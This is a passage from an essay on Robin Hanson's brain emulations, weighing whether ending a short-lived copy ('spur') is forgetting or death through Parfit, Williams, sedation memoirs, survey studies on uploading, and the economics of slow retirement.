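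Employers could also test spurs without telling them when. In *The Age of Em*, emulations agree to spend some of their time in simulations that they can't distinguish from reality, and anyone in an unusual situation suspects a test. A spur tempted to sabotage a contract would have to consider that the contract might not be real. It may not care about failing the test if it is going to end either way, but its clan would learn something about all the other copies from the failure.

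The plumber's arrangement offers a more attractive incentive because one copy in a thousand continues. If the firm kept whichever copy did the best work, every copy would have a reason to work well, and the survivor would remember the job that went best. But a one-in-a-thousand chance is a small reward, and Hanson expects clans to avoid having their members compete with one another.

Someone could also try to settle terms long before any copy exists. *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* (2015) lists the conditions under which LoadBear promises that future copies of himself will cooperate with whoever runs them. The copies must not start with unreasonable debts, and must have either a reasonable chance of paying those debts off or their freedom. Nobody may torture them, and they must be able to contact people outside. The FAQ gives two reasons why a copy would keep the promise.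 Whoever runs the copy could slow it down or delete it, and a record of keeping his word would make it easier for at least one LoadBear to survive indefinitely. The first reason wouldn't persuade a spur that will end regardless. The second might, if the spur cares about the survival of any LoadBear and not only its own. The condition about outside contact would also forbid using LoadBear's copies in a safe.

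*Book Review* expects a less gentle solution, in which an employer simply gives the daydreaming contract drafter a stronger dose of a simulated stimulant.

Hanson's answer to the stress of frequent endings is to retire spurs cheaply by running them at perhaps a thousandth of their working speed. A retired spur would see the outside world speed up and find out what the future held, which he thought was perhaps "not such a bad retirement". The offer would give a reluctant spur something to look forward to as its end approached, and an employer could make it depend on good work. Retirement suits the plumber better than the auditor. A retired auditor would still remember the accounts, so the company would have to keep it away from everyone else for as long as the secret mattered.

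## Whether a day nobody will remember ends in a death

Hanson expects emulations to see a spur's ending as forgetting an afternoon. People already forget an hour or an evening, so we can look at what they do during that time and whether they are afraid.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) describes sleeping pills he had taken that erase the memory of the end of the evening. Someone who takes one may stay awake for an hour and later remember only the first half. Parfit writes that during the second half-hour he was on a "psychological branch-line", meaning that he could remember his past but would never remember what he was thinking then. If he solved a practical problem during that time, he would wake up without the decision, so he had to write himself a letter, as he would to another person, and leave it where he was bound to see it. He once found such a letter under his razor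 and had no memory of writing it.

When Parfit wrote the letter, he was in much the same position as a spur at the end of its task. He had done some thinking and could pass on the result, but nobody would remember doing the thinking. The letter is the only evidence of how he felt at the time, and it contains a practical decision and doesn't seem to have been a goodbye.

### What people do with an hour they will forget

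Sedation gives longer examples. In *My hour of memoryless lucidity* (2024), Eric Neyman describes the hour after his wisdom tooth surgery, when the drugs left him alert but unable to remember anything for more than about two minutes. He multiplied 27 by 69 correctly, though his girlfriend had to keep reminding him of the numbers, and he did slightly better than usual at a word puzzle. He kept asking her the same few questions, such as how the surgery had gone and whether his drip was still in. None of the questions he lists is about what would happen to him when the hour was over. Afterwards he called the experience fascinating.

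In a similar account in MJA InSight+ (2014), Jane McCredie thought her first words after an anaesthetic had been "There are no polar bears in Antarctica". A nurse told her that the two of them had already talked about her work. Her surgeon had also visited, and she had asked him several questions.

Only Brad Templeton brings up death. In *Squicky memory erasure story with propofol*, he recalls being told about conversations he'd had under Versed, a sedative that stops people forming new memories. He thinks of the self who had them as a "fork", and supposes it might have thought itself "doomed to a sort of death" if it had known what was coming. He is guessing, since he can't remember what the fork thought.

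These people report no fear, but they have forgotten the hour in which they would have felt it, so Neyman's girlfriend is a better witness. Even so, a man who loses every thought within two minutes can't spend an hour dreading something. Two people who replied to Neyman's post add a little more evidence. One had a concussion as a teenager and "rebooted" every few minutes, and the family said it had been very stressful because of the disorientation. The other, like a spur, knew in advance that they would forget, because a nurse told them before an anaesthetic that they wouldn't remember her talking to them. They took this as a challenge, asked her for a word, and later remembered the word and almost nothing else.

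People forget far more evenings because of alcohol than because of surgery. The Psychologist reports a survey in which 61% of students had had a total or partial blackout while drunk. These students wanted to know what they had done, and often asked friends who had also been drunk, so they evidently regarded the forgotten hours as their own.

All of these people also expected to go home afterwards, and a spur doesn't.

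### Parfit's branch line

The phrase "branch-line" comes from a thought experiment in Parfit's book. He imagines entering a scanner on Earth and pressing a button. The scanner destroys his brain and body while recording the exact state of every cell. The recording takes three minutes to reach Mars, where another machine builds a replica out of new matter. The replica remembers pressing the button and has the cut from that morning's shave. People disagree about whether this is a fast way to travel or a way of dying.

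Years later, a new scanner makes the recording without destroying him, but it damages his heart, and he learns that he will die within a few days. He can talk to his replica on Mars, who promises to look after his wife and children and to finish his book. Parfit holds that "being destroyed and Replicated is about as good as ordinary survival," though most of us would feel that the man on Earth faces something almost as bad as an ordinary death.

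To reach this conclusion, he imagines surgeons replacing some of your cells with exact duplicates. If they replace 1%, you clearly survive. If they replace all of them, they have in effect teletransported you. Anyone who thinks this kills you has to believe that at some percentage, replacing a few more cells makes the difference between life and death. Nobody could find that percentage, because whatever it was, the patient who woke up would be exactly like you and would believe he was you.

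You could avoid this by saying that you survive however many cells the surgeons replace, but Parfit's second series of operations rules this out. Here the surgeons replace more and more of your cells with ones modelled on Greta Garbo's, until the person who wakes up is a replica of Garbo and clearly not you. But each operation differs only trivially from the next, so it is hard to believe in a sharp line here either. Parfit concludes that in the middle of the series there is no further fact about whether you have survived. He compares it to a club that stops meeting and starts again years later with the same name and rules. Once you know that history, there is nothing more to find out about whether it is the same club.

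If survival consists only of connections like these, they are what we have reason to care about. *What Matters in Survival* gives Parfit's name for them, Relation R, which is psychological connectedness and continuity with the right kind of cause. Parfit thinks any cause counts as the right kind. Unlike identity, Relation R can hold between you today and two different people tomorrow.

A spur can apply this argument to itself. When it ends, the original still has its character, its plans, and every memory except those of the last hour. The lost memories are a problem for the argument, and the branch-line case has the same problem, because the replica on Mars never learns what the dying man thought in his last days. Parfit answers with the sleeping pill. On the evening he took it, he was related to the man who would wake up in his bed much as the dying man is related to his replica, and nobody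 thinks taking a sleeping pill is nearly as bad as dying.

An obvious reply is that Parfit had nothing to fear because he woke up the next morning in the same brain. Parfit would answer that the brain matters only because it carries the psychological connections. Someone who isn't persuaded could also draw the opposite conclusion from the comparison, that the pills are worse than they seem.

*Fission, sameness, and survival* finds a problem in Parfit's definitions. As he specifies it, Relation R holds across branches as well as along them. Suppose someone makes a spur at nine and ends it at ten. The spur at ten is linked back to the mind at nine, which is linked forward to the original at ten. The spur therefore has Relation R to the original if a chain of links may go back and then forward. If the chain may only go forward, nobody carries on from the spur. When Parfit wrote that the man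 who woke up would not be continuous with him, he was counting only forward links. A spur could still take comfort from how much it has in common with the original, but it would be wrong to say it continues as the original.

Parfit (1987) adds in *A Response* that if being replicated is as good as ordinary survival, then ordinary survival is no better than being replicated. On his view, the special tie that we fear losing when we die never existed. He admits that he finds this hard to believe, and that the old belief returns when he forgets the arguments. So a spur that accepted his view would fear its ending less, partly because it valued survival less.

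*You Survive Teletransportation* (2022) defends a similar conclusion, that teletransportation doesn't differ in any relevant way from ordinary survival. But it discusses a machine that destroys the old body, so only one person is left, whereas a spur and its original exist at the same time. Parfit says that when two lives overlap in this way, there are probably two people, and it matters which of them feels a pain. So even on his view, a spur should care how its own hour goes.

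### The spur and the sedated patient

| | Sedated patient | Spur |
|---|---|---|
| Brains or machines | One | Two |
| Minds running at once | One | Two |
| Lost stretch | Half an hour to a day | Often an hour, up to a day |
| Knowledge beforehand | Often a warning, which the patient may forget | Knows until the end |
| Traces left behind | A few | Only its work and any notes |
| Afterwards | The same brain carries on | That copy never runs again |

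Which of these differences matter depends on what you think a person's survival consists in.

On a psychological view, the number of machines doesn't matter, nor does whether both minds run at once. The length of the lost stretch does matter, because a longer one contains more that nobody else will have. Any traces it leaves in memory matter too. Hours after his operation, Neyman could still remember two of the seven letters from the word puzzle, whereas a spur's experiences leave nothing in the original's mind unless the spur writes them down. Knowing beforehand that its memories will be lost helps, because it gives the spur a reason to leave the original a note.

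On a bodily view, whether the day ends in a death depends on the number of machines. Parfit sets out the best version of this view, on which you survive only if enough of your brain continues to exist as the brain of a living person and hasn't branched. The patient passes this test, but the spur fails it, whether it has run for a minute or a month. An emulation could hardly live by this view, because it would have to believe that it had never been the person whose brain was scanned, and perhaps that it died whenever a technician moved it to a new server.

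The last row of the table matters most to people who think of survival as a continuing stream of consciousness. Neyman was awake throughout, and his memoryless hour ran straight into an afternoon that he does remember. Parfit fell asleep, so anyone who doesn't think that sleep kills us has to say that the same brain resumes the stream in the morning. The spur's stream never resumes, and on this view it doesn't matter how long the hour was or that the original is enjoying the evening.

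An employer could remove most of the differences in the table. Suppose a firm saves a snapshot of a worker at nine, lets her work until ten, then restarts the snapshot on the same machine, erasing the hour. Only one machine and one running mind are involved, and most people would probably say she had lost an hour. Now suppose the firm starts the snapshot on a second machine at nine, instead of waiting until ten, and shuts down the first machine when the work is done. The hour of work feels the same in both cases. It is hard to see why it should matter to the worker whether her other self spent that hour in storage or running on the second machine.

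This comparison can support either view. If the first arrangement is only forgetting, then perhaps the second is too. But someone who believes in the stream could say that the worker's experience stops at ten in both cases, and that both arrangements therefore end her. The case of the sedated patient doesn't help us decide, because no sedative puts a brain back exactly as it was at nine o'clock.

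### When the copy expects no more experience

A spur with five minutes left may have read all of Parfit's work and still wonder what it will experience in ten minutes. Parfit (1982) describes how someone who rejects his view might think about dying and leaving a replica behind. If the replica will finish their masterpiece and care for their children, they may grudgingly admit that at least their years of work won't be lost.

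Parfit distinguishes two kinds of concern about the future. Derivative concern comes from caring about other things, as when you want to stay alive to finish a book or protect your family. Direct concern is the dread of pain or death itself. The original takes care of nearly all of a spur's derivative concerns, and does so better than any will or life insurance policy could for a dying human. But the dread remains unless the spur comes to believe, as Parfit does, that it rests on a mistake.

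Our intuitions about blame suggest that most of us don't believe shared memories and character are enough for survival. Parfit imagines that he committed a crime before the scan and that the police catch his replica, whom he calls Backup. Backup protests that he can't deserve punishment for something that happened before he existed, and most people would agree. But if sharing a criminal's memories and character doesn't make Backup guilty, why should a spur survive in an original who shares its memories and character? Parfit gives up both intuitions, and he accepts that we might then have to conclude that nobody ever deserves punishment.

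What the spur has reason to expect also depends on when you ask. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) considers a traveller who is "faxed" to Mars while the original stays on Earth. He asks whether, before the trip, you would have at best a 50/50 chance of finding yourself still on Earth, and whether you could improve your odds of ending up on Mars by ordering a thousand copies there. If chances go by the number of copies, Hanson's plumber, who becomes a thousand copies every morning, has one chance in a thousand of getting the evening off and 999 in a thousand of ending after a two-hour job. Yet every plumber who wakes up the next day remembers getting the evening off every time, so his experience would make him far too confident of getting it again.

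Many people think it absurd to count copies like this. Aaronson replies with a puzzle adapted from Nick Bostrom. You fall asleep in a white room and someone flips a fair coin. If it lands tails, you wake up there alone. If it lands heads, a thousand copies of you wake up in identical white rooms. Most people who wake in a white room would put the chance of heads at one half. Now suppose that heads puts 999 of the copies in blue rooms instead. If you start from one half, waking in a white room should convince you that the coin almost certainly landed tails, which many people find just as absurd. The puzzle shows that refusing to count copies isn't simply common sense, though it doesn't prove that the plumber should count his. Once the copies have woken up and received their jobs, a plumber no longer has any odds to consider, because he knows that he is one of the 999.

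### Williams on pain you won't remember

In *The Self and the Future* (1970), the philosopher Bernard Williams asks you to imagine that someone who has you in his power says he will torture you tomorrow. You are frightened. Your captor adds that by then you will have forgotten the warning, then that you will have lost all your memories, then that you will have false ones instead, and then that the false ones will fit the life of another living man, because a machine will have copied them from his brain. None of this helps. Lastly, he tells you that the other man will receive your memories in exchange. This changes only what happens to the other man, so Williams asks why you should stop being afraid now if you were right to be afraid before.

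Most of us would dread an operation without anaesthetic even if a pill would erase the memory afterwards. So if a spur's hour is painful, the fact that nobody will remember it doesn't excuse the pain. The last step of the story also bears on the spur's ending, because the original's evening off happens to someone else. Williams's reasoning suggests that it can't change what the spur has to expect.

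But unlike Williams's victim, the spur expects to feel nothing. Williams chose physical pain because it depends little on a person's character or beliefs. How bad it is to end may depend on them a great deal. A spur loses very little by ending if all it wants is to see the contract finished, but much more if it has just fallen in love.

Williams also tells a version of the story that supports the opposite conclusion. Two men, A and B, are about to exchange memories and characters, and each selfishly chooses which body should afterwards get $100,000 and which should be tortured. If the body with A's memories is tortured against A's wishes, the person in it will complain that this is not what he chose. Told this way, A seems to go where his memories go, so he should choose the money for B's body. Williams ends up unsure which choice would be wise, and finds that disturbing. He doesn't think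 it helps to call the case borderline, because a frightened man can't use the information that it is undecidable whether he will be the one in pain.

This is awkward for Parfit, who would tell someone about to use the teletransporter that the question of whether they will wake up is empty. It is less awkward for a spur, because by the end of the hour there are two people and the spur knows which of them is about to stop.

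Ninan (2021), in *Williams on the self and the future*, sets out the main replies. Carol Rovane and Tamar Szabó Gendler take the conflict between the two stories to show that our judgments about such cases are unreliable. Theodore Sider takes it to show that there may be no fact about whether body or mind makes someone the same person. Ninan thinks that all of them, and Williams too, have misread the frightening version, and he adds another. Your captor says that you will wake up tomorrow with your memories intact but in a stranger's body, and that he will torture you then. You would be just as afraid. So when we imagine these cases from the inside, we fear for whoever the story calls "you", whatever body that person has. Ninan argues that these reactions favour what Parfit calls the simple view, on which being the same person is a separate fact that no amount of bodily or mental continuity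 settles. Ninan doesn't claim that the view is true.

A spur could be told "you will stop at ten and never wake up", which is frightening, or "you will go home tonight with no memory of this", which sounds like a minor nuisance. Both are easy to imagine, so neither reaction is much evidence of which description is correct. From the spur's side, the first is safer because it covers only what the spur will and won't experience, while the second also assumes that the original is "you", which people disagree about.

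### After an hour, a month and ten years

Aaronson judges the deletion of an emulation by what the rest of the world loses. He opposes any irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts or perspectives, except possibly by their owner, and thinks the destruction is worse the longer they took to create and the harder they are to replace. Deleting the last copy of an emulation should therefore count as murder. But if other copies exist, someone can restore the deleted one from backup, so deleting it seems "at worst like property damage". He considers it an advantage that people can apply this standard without settling whether emulations are conscious.

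That is also its weakness here, because most people think murder wrongs the victim even if the victim had nothing to teach anyone. The exception for owners causes trouble as well. The original may throw away a spur's thoughts if they belong to the original, but if they belong to the spur, then throwing them away at least damages the spur's property.

Aaronson's reasoning works best for a stored backup that has never run, because such a file contains nothing that the surviving copy lacks. Once a copy has started to run, it has experiences that no backup contains, and the question becomes how many of these it has.

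A spur that ends after an hour has very few memories that the original lacks. If the original is forty, they share about 350,000 hours of life, and the spur has lived only one hour that the original hasn't. At the running cost used earlier, another spur could repeat that hour's work for $1.14, so the world loses almost nothing unless the first spur had a good idea that it didn't have time to write down.

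After a month, another run would cost about $833 but would not recreate that month. The copy may have made friends, learned part of a new trade, or changed its mind about something important. Humans sometimes lose a month of memory to a head injury. We consider this a serious loss but not a death, because the patient is still there and friends can tell them what happened. The copy's friends could also tell the original about the month, but the original spent it elsewhere and never met them.

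If someone copies a forty-year-old, then by the time both are fifty they are more like twins who shared a youth than like a person and a backup. One may have married and the other gone into politics, and neither could stand in for the other. If one is then deleted, its last ten years took a long time to create and nobody can replace them, so by Aaronson's own standard, the deletion looks much more like murder than property damage.

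Because the copy is software, however, its lost ten years could be recovered if the operator had kept the first snapshot and a complete record of everything the copy saw and heard, and if the program always did the same thing given the same inputs. Running it again would then produce exactly the same ten years. Neyman saw this on a small scale when he kept asking the same questions in the same circumstances. The damage would come to about $100,000, though the copy's spouse probably wouldn't accept this answer unless somebody actually paid for the rerun.

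On the bodily and stream views, ending a copy kills it whether it has run for an hour or ten years, though more is lost after ten years. On the psychological view, ending a copy is close to forgetting at first and gradually becomes close to death, with no point at which one turns into the other. A law would still need a cut-off, and Parfit's treatment of such lines suggests that it would be arbitrary, since it could hardly be rational to regard one of two nearly identical cases as survival and the other as death. The cut-off would also affect how employers behaved, because a firm that could freely end any copy less than a month old would have a good reason to end its copies on the twenty-ninth day.

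## What living people say about copying, death and uploading

An emulation starts with the attitudes of the person it was copied from, so living people's attitudes are a reasonable first guess at how it would respond to the prospect of working for a day and then ending. Psychologists have asked people about parts of this scenario, such as whether they would upload, which of two duplicates they would be, and how much they fear the end of the self.

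### Who would upload

*Acceptance of cybernetic avatars for capability enhancement* (Aymerich-Franch, Taha and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,001 Dubai residents, who were asked whether they would like robot or digital avatars for sixteen purposes in an ideal future city. Speaking foreign languages was the most popular, with 77.5% in favour. Transferring consciousness to an avatar to become immortal was the least popular, with 34.9% in favour, 35.2% against and the rest neutral. Controlling several avatars at once had 44.7% in favour, but this involves one mind with several bodies, so it is weak evidence about attitudes to copying. Of those surveyed, 85% had a positive view of robots.

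For *Our Futures in Mind Uploading* (2024), Thornton, Lang and colleagues had 128 people spend an average of 71 minutes on a website that told the stories of two uploaded men, using clips from a television comedy and a video game. Afterwards, 38% said they would upload if their body was dying, compared with just over a quarter of the 82 people in an earlier survey. The difference may not be a trend, because both groups were small and the clips may have changed some minds. Only 28% of the website group would accept surviving as a copy.

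These participants ranked mental abuse or torture as their greatest worry and a loss of meaning second. Being "just a copy or clone" tied for third with hacking and loss of privacy. An employer who wanted them as workers would therefore have to reassure them about who controlled the server as well as whether they would survive the transfer.

The most detailed work on why people approve or disapprove of uploading comes from Finland. In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (2018), Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues report four studies with a total of 952 people, some of them American. Participants read about a scientist who fills his brain with tiny machines. The machines replace his neurons one at a time and copy each one to a computer, until his body goes limp and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants then judged whether he had acted morally. Science fiction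 fans approved more, while people who care about purity or are easily disgusted by sexual matters approved less. Researchers found no detectable difference in approval between versions in which he moved into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain, but they split only 160 people among the four versions and could have missed a modest effect.

Laakasuo and colleagues also report that people who fear death and people who condemn suicide were more likely to approve of uploading. They conclude that people see uploading as a way of extending life and not as dying. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The link with fear of death was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for disgust, and the link with suicide may even run the other way. According to the paper's description of its suicide scale, higher scores meant greater approval of suicide, and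 people with higher scores were more likely to approve of uploading. Unless the team reversed the scale before the analysis, approval of uploading went with tolerance of suicide, and some people who approved may have thought that the scientist had died but had a right to end his life.

*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, a survey of 1,007 people, found that approval of uploading was lowest among those who believe in a soul or an afterlife and also feel strongly that their existence matters.

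### Which of the two is you

A spur's ending leaves an almost identical mind alive, so it matters whether people would count that mind as themselves. De Freitas and Rips (2024), in *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?*, asked 350 online workers to imagine scientists making a perfect copy of them, and then to choose who "is you": the original, the copy, both or neither. When the original stayed alive and the story described the copy only from the outside, 87% chose the original, 13% chose both and nobody chose the copy.

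In other versions, the scientists killed the original just before the copy woke up. In a second experiment, which reused one group from the first, De Freitas and Rips also varied how much participants heard about the copy's point of view.

| What participants read | Chose the copy | Chose both |
|---|---|---|
| The original lives, and the story shows the copy from outside | 0% | 13% |
| The scientists kill the original, and the story shows the copy from outside | 11% | 13% |
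| The same, with a request to imagine being the copy | 26% | 15% |
| The same killing, with a line saying that the copy feels just like you | 22% | 27% |
| The same killing, with a full description of waking up as the copy and remembering the old body | 29% | 32% |

In the second row, a perfect duplicate survives, and only 24% of participants think they have survived with it. In the last row, the events are the same, but participants have also read a few sentences from the copy's point of view, and the figure is 61%.

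For a spur, the roles are reversed, because the copy ends and the original lives. If a spur shares people's preference for the original, it should take comfort in thinking of the person at home as the real one. But people also tend to identify with whoever's point of view they have just taken, and a spur has only its own. Both tendencies suggest that someone deciding whether to make a spur will mostly imagine being the one who stays at home.

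Another experiment in the series suggests that people are less likely to choose the copy when the original is also alive. Participants first read the full description of waking up as the copy after the original's death, and 32% chose the copy. When they then learned that the scientists had revived the original, that share fell to 16%. Among those who had first chosen the copy, about a third stayed with it, 41% switched to "both" and 23% switched to the original. It would be odd if your survival depended on what scientists later did to somebody else's body, so these answers may reflect how people assign a single label more than what they would expect to feel.

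People answer very differently when neither duplicate has a better claim to be the original person. In *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, Weaver and Turri told fifty people about Derek, who steps into a teletransporter on Earth and comes out on both Venus and Mars, leaving his house empty. Seventy per cent said that Derek hugged both his wife on Venus and his mother on Mars. In further experiments, people still judged that he was in two places up to a week later, and even after his two bodies had changed in different ways.

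De Freitas and Rips doubt that people mean this literally. In their version, 62% said that both men were Derek, and 57% of another group said that both could get into bed with Derek's wife. The drop is small, and answers to the second question partly depend on what people think his wife would accept. They got better evidence by asking 103 people to imagine being in both houses at once. Only 26% reported imagining two streams of consciousness. The others imagined a single stream that either switched between the houses or showed them side by side.

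An employer could use the difference between these cases. Suppose a firm saves a snapshot of a worker while she sleeps, shuts her down, and in the morning starts two copies, one for the job and one for the day off. Neither copy was already running when the other appeared, so people may be more willing to call both of them her than if the firm had copied her while she was awake. The work, the day off and the ending would be the same either way. If her agreement depends on which method the firm uses, it isn't a very stable guide to what she thinks about ending.

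### Monastics who deny the self

Parfit and many Buddhist philosophers expect people who stop believing in a lasting self to fear death less. Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Death and the Self* by comparing Tibetan Buddhist monastics living in India with lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Indian Hindus and Americans.

The monastics did deny that the self persists. Asked how much they would resemble their future selves, on a scale from 0 ("completely different") to 100 ("exactly the same"), Americans averaged 78.7 across intervals of one week, one year and five years. The monastics averaged 6.1, and every one of them answered zero for the five-year interval. When Nichols and colleagues offered a list of reasons not to fear death, 95% of the monastics chose the statement that no self stays the same over time.

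The Buddhist monastics were also the most afraid of losing the self. Nichols and colleagues asked people how much dying in a year's time would frighten them because of, for example, "the loss and destruction of the self". On a scale of 1 to 7, the 300 monastics averaged 5.74, and every other group averaged between 3.04 and 3.63. Thirty Buddhist scholars, answering as a good Buddhist should, averaged 2.23. The monastics did not fear death more than most other groups in every respect, but they did fear the end of the self, which their doctrine should have made harmless.

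In a second test, people imagined having six months to live and one dose of medicine that would give them six more. They could keep it or give it to a stranger with the same illness, who might gain anything from a month to more than five years. Among the monastics, 72.1% said they would keep the medicine however much the stranger would gain. In each of the other groups, between 26% and 34% said the same.

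Nichols and colleagues think the monastics believe the doctrine but still feel like the same person over time, because remembering your past makes it seem to have happened to you. Buddhist writers similarly hold that argument can remove a philosophical belief in the self, but only long meditation can remove the instinctive one. None of the people in the study were long-term meditators. People who are unusually afraid of death may also be drawn to monasteries, or years of studying impermanence may keep death on their minds. The study compared groups at one time, so it can't separate these explanations.

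The lay Buddhists rejected the idea of an unchanging core self much more than Americans did, but they feared losing the self about as much. So the no-self doctrine may not increase fear, but it wasn't associated with less fear in any of these groups.

This matters for Hanson's prediction that emulations will regard a spur that ends as a part of themselves they choose not to remember. An emulation could say this sincerely, and teach it to others, and still be frightened when it is a spur about to end. Unlike the monastics, a spur has a living original that shares its plans and nearly all of its memories, which is perhaps more consoling than a doctrine. But a spur can't get used to ending by practice, as a meditator might, because no spur remembers an earlier ending.

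### How long people want to live

Most people in these surveys who want more life don't want an unlimited amount. When Thornton and colleagues offered a choice between living forever and "a fixed term of extra life which you decide", 41% chose the fixed term, over a third preferred to live forever, and around a quarter wanted neither. People who chose the fixed term spoke of having time to finish things and say goodbye, and some compared immortality to a life sentence. One person who liked the idea of living indefinitely said it would have to include the choice to stop.

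Mou, Lan and Lu (2025), in *Emerging Media Use and Acceptance of Digital Immortality*, found similar wariness among 462 Chinese adults with an average age of about 24. Participants described how they imagined four futures and how each made them feel, and coders scored the answers from strongly negative to strongly positive. Responses to an immortal body were the most negative, more so than those to ordinary death. Responses to the mind continuing online after the body dies were more mixed.

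People can accept an end to their lives, and some would like to set the date, but this doesn't show that they would accept the short lives an employer might offer. The fixed term that Thornton and colleagues described was extra life, and the person living it chose the length. A spur gets only an hour or a day, depending on the job. Slow retirement comes closer to what these people asked for, provided that the retired copy can leave when it likes.

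When Thornton and colleagues asked people what would make an uploaded life worth living, the most common answer was staying connected to others, especially loved ones. New experiences came next, and several people wanted a purpose or a cause. Work could supply the purpose, but a copy left alone in a hotel room to finish a report would have no loved ones with it unless the firm copied them too.

### The people who would volunteer

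An employer could copy a few willing minds, so the attitudes of people who might choose to be scanned matter more than the average attitude. Biostasis practitioners, who preserve people after death in the hope of reviving them later, are about as close as we can get to that group. For *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) invited 46 practitioners to answer a questionnaire, and 22 did.

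Twenty-two people in a field devoted to revival were asked whether an emulation, done as well as possible, would be a genuine revival in which the person's experience continued. Thirteen mostly or fully expected that it would and three leaned that way, for a total of 73%. Five people, or 23%, at least leaned against it, and one was unsure. For comparison, McKenzie and colleagues cite a survey of cryonicists in which about half felt that an emulation would be them in the ways that matter, and a survey of philosophers in which 40.1% considered teletransportation death and 35.2% considered it survival.

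People who believe an emulation would be them can still disagree about ending a spur. McKenzie and colleagues didn't ask the practitioners about this, but they describe two published positions among supporters of emulation. One is that a branch immediately becomes a distinct person, and terminating it is a death. The other, which they attribute to Kenneth Hayworth, is that identity consists mainly of memories, so creating and deleting branches could be permissible as long as the memories persist. A spur's last hour of memories is lost, so the one-day job is permissible even under the second position only if so small a loss doesn't matter.

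Believing that an emulation would be you can also make you more cautious about the terms on which it would run. McKenzie and colleagues point out that it is more worrying to imagine your mind running on a system controlled by someone who doesn't care about your interests if you think that mind would be you.

That second kind of volunteer may not be rare. *The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo et al., 2021) found that Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends, predicts approval of uploading. People who approve of uploading might not volunteer for it. But if manipulative people volunteered in larger numbers, some of their copies would promise to finish the contract and end quietly, then do whatever suited them.

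A more general difficulty is that scanning and spur work may attract opposite kinds of people. Most people who want to upload want to go on living, and practitioners of biostasis have built careers around that wish, but an employer of spurs wants someone who is content to stop after a day. A few people may want to upload and also accept stopping, perhaps because they care only that some copy of them continues. The employer would have to find them among people who were scanned mostly to avoid dying, and reluctance to end may well be more common in that group than in the general public.

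One practitioner wrote on the questionnaire that "identity is as identity does". A faithful emulation of somebody enthusiastic about surviving this way would stay enthusiastic, while an emulation of somebody with philosophical reservations would wake up unhappy unless that person had already accepted the idea. If so, an emulation's delight at having survived is no evidence that the person survived, since it would be delighted either way. But the delight is good evidence of what the emulation will want next. The enthusiast was scanned in order to survive, so a faithful emulation will still want to survive when somebody offers it a day's work followed by deletion.

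## A short job followed by slow retirement

An employer who can't find enough people willing to stop after a day could instead offer slow retirement, one of the options in Karnofsky's hotel-room sketch. This should appeal to people who had their brains scanned to survive. How much they should want it depends on how much life they would get, and a copy that has worked for only one day might get about a weekend.

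### Why career workers retire too

Like spurs, workers who carry on from one day to the next can retire. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson writes that they stop being competitive within "a subjective few centuries". In talks he usually puts the limit at about one century, which takes five weeks of clock time at 1,000 times human speed. Employers then replace the worker, often with a slightly younger copy of the same person who has trained in slightly newer methods.

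Hanson thinks minds decay even when their hardware doesn't. In the Overcoming Bias post *More Than Death, Fear Decay*, he argues that firms, programs and brains all adapt by changing their internal design, and that these changes accumulate and are hard to undo. Programmers call this rot. After enough alterations, each new change to a program breaks something else, and it becomes easier to write a new program. People seem to go through something similar as they lose "fluid" intelligence, the ability to handle unfamiliar problems, but keep "crystallised" intelligence, their accumulated knowledge. Lemire (2015) named the idea "Hanson's law of computing" and asked whether an artificial intelligence would grow old. Hanson still defends the claim about large programs, most recently in the podcast episode *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025).

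Some readers of his blog, Overcoming Bias, were not convinced. In one discussion, a reader pointed out that neurons die and plaques build up in old brains, so mental decline may be ordinary biological ageing, which an emulation needn't copy. In another, a reader argued that code rots because programmers must understand it before changing it, whereas a brain learns without anyone understanding it. Someone else compared the brain to a program's data, such as the learned weights of a neural network, which can keep adapting indefinitely. The reply was that code rots even on perfect hardware, and that a tangled design is harder for anything to modify, including a mind that modifies itself.

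Evidence from living people can't settle this, because every old mind studied so far was running on an old brain. Hanson also admits that generalist species are an exception to his rule. They have stayed adaptable for eons, and he guesses that this required large evolutionary tradeoffs. Engineers might learn to make the same tradeoffs for an emulated mind. The limit of a century is therefore a guess, and experience might outweigh inflexibility for much longer in some jobs than in others. But an employer who can choose between a worker and a copy of that worker from fifty years earlier needs only a small difference to prefer one, and the other has to live on savings.

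### What slowness saves

Hanson's description of slow retirement as "very cheap" is easy to misread. Running more slowly lowers the cost per clock day, but a subjective day costs the same at any speed. At $10,000 per subjective year, a retiree running at a thousandth of human speed costs only $10 per clock year, but it experiences less than nine hours in that year. That is $1.14 per subjective hour, the same as a working spur costs.

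Running slowly does, however, postpone the bills. A retiree that won't live its next day until next year can invest the $27 that day will cost until then. The length of a retirement therefore depends on how fast the retiree's savings grow and how long it is before something destroys the retiree or its savings.

Hanson doesn't calculate this length. The calculation here is a new one that uses his figures. Suppose an employer sets aside a fraction *f* of the cost of running a copy for one workday, and invests it at a return of *r* per clock day. If the retiree spends only the return, the fund never shrinks, and it pays for *f* × *r* subjective days in every clock day. That is the same as saying that the retiree can run forever at this speed:

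speed = *f* × *r* times human speed

Nothing lasts forever, so suppose there is also a constant chance *h* per clock day of losing everything, because the civilization collapses or someone takes the money. The average retiree then lasts 1 ÷ *h* clock days. Multiplying this by the speed gives:

expected retirement = *f* × *r* ÷ *h* subjective days per day worked

Hanson expects the emulation economy to double about every month. If investments grow as fast as the economy, their return *r* is about 0.0228 per day. He thinks the era may last only a year or two. If retirees on average lose everything after two years, *h* is 1 in 730, and *r* ÷ *h* is about 17. Setting aside a tenth of a day's running cost, or $2.74, therefore buys an expected retirement of 1.7 subjective days, compared with 2.4 hours if the emulation spent the money straight away. The retiree would run at about 1/440 of human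 speed, so each of its days would take 14 months.

An employer could afford to fund a longer retirement. A spur costs half as much per hour of work as a worker with a twelve-hour day, so an employer could set aside a full day's running cost, enough for 17 days of retirement, and still break even. But the competition that drives wages down would also push *f* down. If Ana is content to end and Ben insists on 1.7 days of retirement, Ana's copies have hardware costs a tenth lower, and Ben's have to be better at the job to make up for it.

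Career workers do much better under the same formula. A worker that saves an amount equal to a tenth of its running cost throughout a subjective century accumulates ten years' worth of running costs before interest. It could then retire at about 83 times human speed, which is slow only compared with its former colleagues, and expect 170 more subjective years.

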